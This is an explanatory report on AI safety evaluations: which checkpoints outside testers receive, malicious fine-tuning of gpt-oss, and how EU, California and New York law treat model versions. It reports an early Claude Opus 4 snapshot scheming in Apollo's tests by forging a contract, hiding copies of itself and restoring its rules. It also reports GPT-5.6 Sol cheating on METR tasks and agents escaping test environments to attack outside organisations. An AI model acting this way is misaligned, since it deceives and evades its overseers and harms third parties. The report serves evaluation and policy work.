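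The biology version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's biology tests except one, where it led by one point. The model card, however, shows o3 ahead on that test. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, while the card's scores come from the release version, which may explain the difference. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On a separate set of tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 on average.

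Extra training made much less difference to hacking. On professional-level puzzles, the version trained for hacking scored three points below o3, and no model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so a helpful-only version had no hidden ability to reveal. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and mistakes with tools.

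A better harness might reduce such mistakes, and Wallace and colleagues admit that theirs was simple. They tried several ways to raise the model's score, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

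### Did gpt-oss add to what was already available?

Even below the High threshold, gpt-oss could have been more useful to attackers than the open models they already had. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. In SecureBio's tests, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

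While OpenAI was testing, two more Chinese open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology, although gpt-oss was clearly better than all three rivals on one new test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. If it had released gpt-oss before those two models came out, the same weights would have looked like more of an advance.

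OpenAI didn't give the rival models any extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. Ideally, a developer would calculate:

added ability = worst version of the new model − worst version of any existing open model

Suppose a new model scores 40 on a dangerous task as released and 55 after an attacker retrains it, while the best existing model scores 45 as released and 50 after retraining. The new model raises the highest score an attacker can reach by five points. Comparing the retrained new model with the released version of its rival, as OpenAI did, gives ten points, which overstates the increase but is the safer mistake. Comparing the two released versions gives minus five, which wrongly suggests that the new model adds no danger.

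Even a perfect comparison with existing models can miss risk that builds up across releases. Ten releases could each add only a little to the one before and together take open models past a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also considering absolute risk, which for gpt-oss meant relying on o3's rating.

### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. It added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, reported refusals separately from other failures and tried a stronger harness for hacking.

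OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. It did not apply the stronger harness to every test, because it expected little gain. It kept ProtocolQA despite a suggestion to drop it, because the test measured something the other tests did not. It did not calculate how much an open model could add by answering questions that a closed model refused. Its reason was that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

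METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, and its main remaining concern was the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model slightly better than o3 might therefore have crossed the threshold, depending on how OpenAI weighed that one test. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

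OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss is incomplete because readers can see that the fine-tuned model was usually weaker than o3 but can't check how far o3 was below High. METR counted eight of its recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. The difference seems to be the request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partly met.

The review found that an early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model. But METR reviewed the method rather than the model, using a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on a fine-tuned o4-mini. It didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its public statement. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions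 did not change.

### Meta's assessment of Code World Model

Other developers don't always test the most dangerous version of a model. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), Meta compared CWM, an open-weight coding model, with three other open models and did no malicious fine-tuning on any of them.

| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
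| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 25.0% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 63.6% | 61.4% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 40.7% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| Finding errors in lab procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 12.5% |

CWM did not come first on any of these tests. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risks from existing open models and rated it "moderate", which allowed the release.

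Meta tried to bring out the models' best performance by testing several system prompts and reporting the highest score in each area. On written chemistry and biology questions, CWM did best with no system prompt, so Meta used that setting. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it doesn't deal with refusals. Meta noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking puzzle without trying to solve it, and suspected that safety training was the cause. Several answers from gpt-oss-120b looked like such partial refusals, which may help explain why it solved none of the puzzles rated hard.

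Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a weak reason, because one expert can retrain an open model and publish the result, and attackers who can't train anything can then download it. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

The omission probably mattered less for CWM than it would have for gpt-oss. CWM has 32 billion weights, compared with about 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. On virology troubleshooting, retraining would have had to add 17 points just to match gpt-oss-120b as Meta tested it. Meta has no measurement that rules out a large gain, though. It calls fine-tuning a valuable direction and intends to explore it when assessing future open models.

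## METR, SecureBio, Apollo and the government institutes: which versions outside testers receive

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as CWM and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version of a closed model. A few organisations regularly get such access. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people they work for. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models before release.

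### What the testers received

The table shows seven engagements. The details for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4 come from the testers' own reports: METR (2026), SecureBio, and Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. The GPT-4.5 row comes from OpenAI's (2025) system card. The details for the government institutes come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of system card passages that an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked. A dash marks a detail that the source doesn't give.

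| Tester | Model | Version received | Safeguards | Time allowed | Released version retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4.5 | Earlier checkpoint | – | 7 days | By OpenAI only, with automated tests |
| Apollo | Claude Opus 4 | Early snapshot | Apollo didn't know | – | Yes, after launch |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshot | – | Under a week | – |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | One week | – |
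| AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 3 working days | – |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release checkpoints | Outside biology filter off, trained refusals on | 8 days | – |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Apparently reduced in the railfree version | – | Final checkpoint tested before launch |

METR's access improved greatly between February 2025 and June 2026. For GPT-4.5, it had a week with an earlier checkpoint and some of OpenAI's internal results. It estimated the model's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, at about 30 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final checkpoint, the railfree version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness.

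METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably because the model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The problem was in the tests, so a better checkpoint would not have narrowed that range. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The result applies only to the version METR tested, and OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

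Later access wasn't always to the final model. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model, but its observations dated from 23 September and described an early snapshot. METR found the snapshot substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That finding probably held for the released model. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but applying that view to the released model requires more caution, because Anthropic had another 47 days to improve it. METR referred readers to a more recent assessment, for which it had seen much more internal information.

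### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. Apollo put an early snapshot into simulated jobs where deceiving its overseers would help it reach a goal. Apollo calls such deception *scheming*. In the most extreme transcript, the model forged a contract, with fake signatures from regulators, that bound its company to the model's preferred strategy for ten years. It also drafted a press release announcing the strategy, hid backup copies of the model file and wrote scripts to keep restoring its rules. Apollo noted that the plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, because the model had set up one of its scheduled tasks incorrectly.

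Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice in the system card and explained why it thought the released model was better. The snapshot had obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. Anthropic had accidentally left the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts out of its training, though it didn't think this was the only cause. It made several changes to training to fix the problem. In one Anthropic test, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final Opus 4 complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models. Anthropic also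 pointed out that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that company names such as "SocialMedia Co." made them artificial.

At launch, nobody had run Apollo's tests on the final Opus 4, only on an earlier snapshot. Anthropic relied on its own automated audit, which included similar scenarios, to conclude that the released model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

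A dangerous ability found in an early checkpoint usually survives into the released model, because later training rarely removes skills. A tendency to deceive, which is what Apollo found, is less likely to survive, because developers use the last stages of training to change this sort of behaviour. Readers had good reason to expect the released Opus 4 to deceive less than the checkpoint Apollo tested, but they couldn't tell how much less.

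Apollo ran its tests on the released model, using seven tasks and two kinds of prompt, and Anthropic allowed it to publish the comparison. One transcript includes a file dated 27 May, so Apollo probably ran the tests within weeks of launch.

| Prompt | Tasks with less scheming | Tasks with more scheming | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: gives a goal and adds that nothing else matters | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
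| Mild: gives a goal without emphasis, or no goal | 5 | 1 | Roughly halved |

Later training therefore did help, as Anthropic said, but only under the mild prompts. That doesn't fit well with Anthropic's explanation, because if the snapshot had schemed mainly out of too much deference to system prompts, correcting that fault should have helped most under the most forceful prompts. One possible reason it didn't is that the new training taught Opus 4 to refuse openly harmful instructions, whereas many of Apollo's prompts gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and any harmful means were the model's own choice.

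Anthropic's comparison with other deployed models was also too generous. Even the halved scheming rate was higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model Apollo tested, though the comparison could still be fair if other companies' models schemed as often.

Apollo hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards the company would add, and afterwards it wasn't sure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It wrote that readers had sometimes misunderstood the statement, although Fortune (2025) correctly reported that the advice concerned an early version. Apollo would now say that everyday users were likely to encounter some forms of deception, and would recommend that Anthropic find the cause and do more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic had done much of this before the public release.

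The tests already existed, so a few days with the release candidate would probably have let Apollo publish the comparison at launch. Its work with OpenAI has since come closer to this. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, Apollo compared a "representative final checkpoint" with earlier ones.

A late checkpoint is of little use to outside testers who don't have enough time to test it. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before launching the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

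### Switching off the filter is not enough

OpenAI turned off its external biology filter while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, but the model itself could still refuse. Refusals made little difference on SecureBio's written tests. The later checkpoint refused none of the 322 questions about practical virology and scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test.

The refusals caused much more trouble when the model had to do the work itself. On nine tasks that involved designing proteins with other AI tools, it refused most of the time. After leaving out the refusals, SecureBio judged GPT-5.5 to be about as good as other leading models, but many tasks had too few attempts left to support a firm conclusion. The model also declined to help in every attempt at the planning task, but it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements.

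SecureBio had a similar problem when it tried to judge the safeguards. On a set of harmful requests, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused less often than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4's rate included its outside filter and GPT-5.5's didn't, so SecureBio couldn't tell which product would be safer.

Tests of a version with its trained refusals but without its filter therefore understate what someone could do after getting past the refusals, and they don't show how well the complete product would block that person. SecureBio needed a helpful-only version for the protein tasks and the full product for the refusal test. It would also have needed the final weights, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, two weeks after the testing ended.

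### Who gets reduced safeguards in 2026

METR has the widest access among outside testers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further by announcing "employee-like access" for METR. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace at Anthropic.

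In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AISI also tests models from US companies, including two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

Few organizations appear in the table or among the evaluators Anthropic named in October, and none of them is a university. AISI is the only tester in the table that belongs to a government outside the United States. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, but that doesn't give the office access to unreleased models.

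Everyone else has to use public versions, as Bowen and colleagues did in their chemistry test. Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can download them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the companies had no involvement. An outsider with no connections can therefore examine a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than the strongest American ones.

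### Trusted access as a second route

Some organisations get a model with fewer safeguards to use rather than to test. Examples are Anthropic's cybersecurity programme for Mythos 5 and the one it planned for biologists, and OpenAI's planned programme for cyber defenders. A vetted hospital laboratory or security firm could use such a programme to check a published score in its own field, even though it isn't one of the few official evaluators.

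Testers in Anthropic's planned programme would still not get a helpful-only version, because removing the classifiers outside the model leaves any trained refusals in place. A biologist in the programme also couldn't check the company's claims about hacking, because the cybersecurity safeguards would stay on.

The developer also chooses who gets access, sometimes together with a government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. Partners given access to fix software or design medicines will mostly publish results of that work, as Cloudflare and Mozilla did with their counts of flaws, rather than measurements of how often the model succeeds.

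### Reasons to keep the circle small

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything it knows about its models' safety because some of it could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons also apply to sharing unreleased models with testers.

Misuse is the better reason to limit access to helpful-only versions. If a developer gave 200 university groups access to one, a single careless student or stolen password could let an attacker ask it for help with a weapon. Theft of the weights is less of a worry because METR and SecureBio normally use a model through an API, so the weights stay on the developer's servers.

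Testers can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A small nonprofit or a university department might struggle to match this, which is a fair reason to start with a few experienced testers.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a test version, since a tester can measure a model without learning how the company trained it. Secrecy matters more for the background information testers need to interpret their results. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

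The case for more testers is that each looks for different things and can check the others' findings. Anthropic's own audit led it to believe that Opus 4 was roughly in line with other models, but Apollo's tests of the same version were less reassuring. More testers would also help with the workload. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it needed more hard tasks.

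### Who controls what testers publish

Access usually comes with conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

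METR wrote the first draft of its summary on Mythos 5.2, which also appears in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free use of the models.

For the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies gave up the right to approve METR's public text. They could still remove private information, and any of them could withdraw silently before approving what METR would disclose about it. A company with embarrassing results could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen results only from the companies that stayed. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

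Despite these pressures, METR has criticised a developer. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

The October arrangement gave METR more information than it could publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent editing because readers can see how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check METR's reasoning, and neither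 can another tester unless Anthropic grants it the same access.

### Proposed minimum standards

Miclchen quotes two 2025 documents on how long testers need. The evaluation standard AEF-1 states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the same period as appropriate for most serious risks.

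Few documented engagements gave testers close to 20 business days with a model. AISI had three with Opus 4.6, and METR had ten with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, though its active testing took only three weeks.

A longer testing period can widen the gap between the tested and released versions, since a tester who starts 20 business days before launch begins with a checkpoint about four weeks older than the product. The developer can avoid this by giving the tester an early checkpoint for the full set of tests and the release candidate for a short second round. Apollo could have repeated its seven tasks on the final Opus 4 this way, without starting again.

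Apollo has also called for outsiders to assess whole training runs instead of a single model. This would be particularly useful for studying deception, because a tester who sees only the final version can't tell whether training removed misbehaviour or taught the model to hide it. METR raised the same concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model with much less visible misbehaviour.

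METR wants to assess each AI developer regularly, whether or not a launch is due. It proposes to examine the developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. These assessments would cover models that never reach the public. Someone would still need to test the product on sale to tell customers whether it matches its published scores.

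When results are published, METR wants at least the right to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether the findings depend on it. It also wants clearer standards for what developers must show to assessors and to the public. Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include expertise and independence, so an evaluator cannot hold shares in the company. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says tests should be repeatable. Repeating a test on a closed model requires the developer to keep the tested checkpoint and let a second evaluator use it.

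## EU, California and New York rules: which version of a model the law looks at

METR, SecureBio and Apollo can test unreleased models only because developers agree to let them. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to assess or report some of the same risks. All three laws determine which models they cover mainly by the amount of computation used in the whole training run. But the reported test results come from particular checkpoints, and the two American laws don't require a company to name the checkpoint it tested.

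### A threshold for the whole training run

The laws count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU market or to public safety, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set the line for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. A common estimate for language models is:

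training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Heron, an invented model with one trillion weights and 30 trillion tokens of training text, would need about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, which is above both the EU and American thresholds. A model with 300 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the EU's systemic-risk rules to apply but not the American laws.

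The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) adds the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. The total can therefore only grow. A model might start below 10^26 operations and pass that threshold during post-training, and every later checkpoint would remain above it.

Test scores can rise or fall from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose Heron's developer adds protection to any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A checkpoint that its staff use in April solves 54. The version it releases in July solves 48, because it refuses some of the tasks, and an October update solves 56. The April and October checkpoints therefore need added protection under the company's policy and the July one doesn't, although all three have the same status under the legal thresholds.

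Compute is a sensible way to decide who has to report, because a company can calculate it before training and can't lower it by testing a weak checkpoint. But it is a much worse measure of danger, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The AI Act therefore has a capability test as well. A model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. It may have to do so before the final checkpoint exists, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 FLOP, and the guidelines expect an estimate before pretraining starts.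 The Commission therefore accepts forecast benchmark scores as evidence. The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, for instance because a checkpoint turns out far better than forecast, the company must notify it again.

A model's systemic-risk classification depends on what it could do without its safeguards, so a company can't avoid the classification by citing them. In the European Commission's view, a highly capable model with good filters still poses systemic risk, and the filters are part of how the company manages that risk.

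### When a changed model is still the same model

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run. However the developer then changes it, before or after release, the Commission counts it as the same model. The guidelines mention distillation, quantization and weight merging as reasons a narrower definition would be hard to apply.

On this view, the near-final o1 checkpoint and the o1 that OpenAI released were one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards, were also one model. This broad definition prevents a developer from avoiding its duties by renaming an update, but it also makes it easier to present a result from one checkpoint as a result for "the model".

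The Commission partly deals with this by requiring risk assessment throughout the model's life, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions such as release. The guidelines don't specify how similar the tested checkpoint must be to the released one. They also aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

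According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that changes another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Orrick confirms in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that this test never applies to the original developer.

For Heron, a third of the compute would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an enormous amount of fine-tuning and more than twice the total for the smaller model above. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing takes only a tiny fraction of that, as the "uncensored" copies of many open models show. The rule spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to which changes make a model more dangerous.

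### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific about versions than the Act or the guidelines. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that most leading Western developers had signed and that Meta had not.

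A company that signs must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe the versions the company offers or uses and how their safeguards and risks differ. It must also explain how test scores compare across versions and test settings, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully brought out the model's abilities.

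These requirements would catch several of the problems in earlier system cards. Heron's developer could not report only that the July release solved 48 tasks, below its threshold of 50. If a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint solved 57, the AI Office should see both figures. The public might not see both, because the full report goes to the regulator.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model and to give them adequate access, for example to the versions with the fewest safeguards. SecureBio lacked such access when it tested GPT-5.5. The Code calls for some outside evaluators to have free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

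A developer can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. The first exception could be a problem for updates, because the developer could claim that little had changed and so avoid the outside tests that might show otherwise.

The Code requires a developer to update its report if a change seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. Further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer can all have this effect, so the Code covers changes in configuration as well as changes to the weights. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before the changed model reaches customers. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing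 relevant has changed.

### What triggers a report in California and New York

California requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so giving METR access to an unreleased checkpoint for evaluation would not trigger a report.

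The third party does not have to be the general public. Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it shared the model with partners, because they used it to find flaws in their own software, not to evaluate the model.

A system card can serve as the report if it includes the required information. Most developers need only give a contact method, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks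 or loss of control.

The list does not require the developer to identify the tested checkpoint, report results with and without safeguards, or explain late changes. OpenAI's original o1 system card could probably have met the list's requirements.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a loose criterion. Smaller frontier developers have to report substantial modifications too, but they don't have to publish a criterion.

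A company might count only changes to the weights as substantial, or only changes that raise a dangerous-capability score. The added safeguards that lowered Fable 5's Mercor score were a substantial change to customers, but a framework concerned with catastrophic risk could reasonably treat them as minor because they made misuse harder.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company could violate the ban if it knew its final checkpoint had become much better at hacking but published an earlier checkpoint's result as if it described the released model, while a company that honestly believed the last weeks of training had changed little would have a good defence. The ban doesn't cover ordinary benchmark claims, so it would not have affected Meta's advertising of Llama 4 Maverick's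 chat rating.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely tracks California's law, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) has the same definitions of a frontier model and of deployment as California's law, and the same trigger for a report. It also leaves the developer to decide what a substantial modification is. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

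New York differs in giving oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) discusses the department's power to make rules. If that power covers substantial modifications, the office could later replace the companies' separate criteria with a common one.

### Models that stay inside the company

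Neither state requires a public report on a model that only the company's own staff use, because no third party has it. But both laws still require a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights.

Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California they can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the new office has to agree to it. A committee paper from the California State Assembly lists the removal of risk assessments for internally used models among the late changes to SB 53. The remaining duty is weaker because it applies to the assessments a company makes under its own framework, and the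 law doesn't prescribe particular tests.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that a separate article on the Act's scope also excludes them. Yet the notification rule can apply before training is complete, and the Commission wants risk assessment from the start of pretraining. These positions are hard to reconcile for a model that a company uses internally for months before deciding whether to sell it.

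### Heron under the three laws

Suppose Heron's developer has more than $500 million in revenue, sells in Europe, California and New York, and has signed the Code. All the events take place in 2027, when New York's law is in force.

| Event | Hacking tasks solved | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: company plans pretraining | – | Notify the Commission within two weeks | No public report |
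| April: staff start using a checkpoint | 54 | Lighter tests under the Code, though the research exemption may apply | Confidential summary of any internal-use assessment |
| June: outside testers get a helpful-only version | 57 | The Code calls for this kind of access | Not a deployment |
| July: public release | 48 | Full assessment and Model Report | Public transparency report |
| October: update with more training | 56 | Same model, but a new assessment comes first if the change undermines the safety case | New report only if the company considers the change substantial |

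The biggest difference comes in October, when the update solves eight more tasks than the July release and passes the company's own threshold. A developer following the Code would struggle to argue that its earlier safety case still held, unless that case was already based on the helpful-only version's score of 57 tasks. In California and New York, the outcome depends on the company's framework. If the framework requires a new report only after, say, a 20% increase in training compute, a short run of reinforcement learning would not trigger one.

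The April checkpoint is also a problem because it passed the company's threshold three months before the public heard anything about Heron. Californian officials might learn of this from a confidential summary. In Europe, whether officials learn of it could depend on how broad the research exemption is.

### Does the AI Act cover an agent that escapes from a test?

The Commission is now dealing with a real case of that question. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and by October had sent both companies formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office had found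 the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. The requests covered the security of test environments, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' interviews with both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped during development.

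An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's argument is stronger if the model has never been on the market. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks out has not supplied it to anyone. The official's phrase about affecting the market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition describes the kind of harm the rules address, not when they start to apply.

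*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and neither company is known to have planned its attacks as trials. This limit therefore probably doesn't help the Commission, even though the agents attacked real organisations.

The Commission may have a stronger argument based on its definition of a model. Suppose a Heron agent escapes in September, while the company is testing the October update. Customers have been using Heron since July, and the guidelines treat the update as the same model, so the company would find it hard to claim that the model was not yet on the market. If the agent had escaped in May, the company's claim to the exemption would be much more convincing, although the Commission could still ask after July whether the company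 had assessed Heron's risks throughout the model's life.

Euronews reported that the real incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. To decide whether that is true under the guidelines, the AI Office would need to know whether customers could use the exact checkpoint that escaped, and also whether that checkpoint came from the same pretraining run as a product already on sale.

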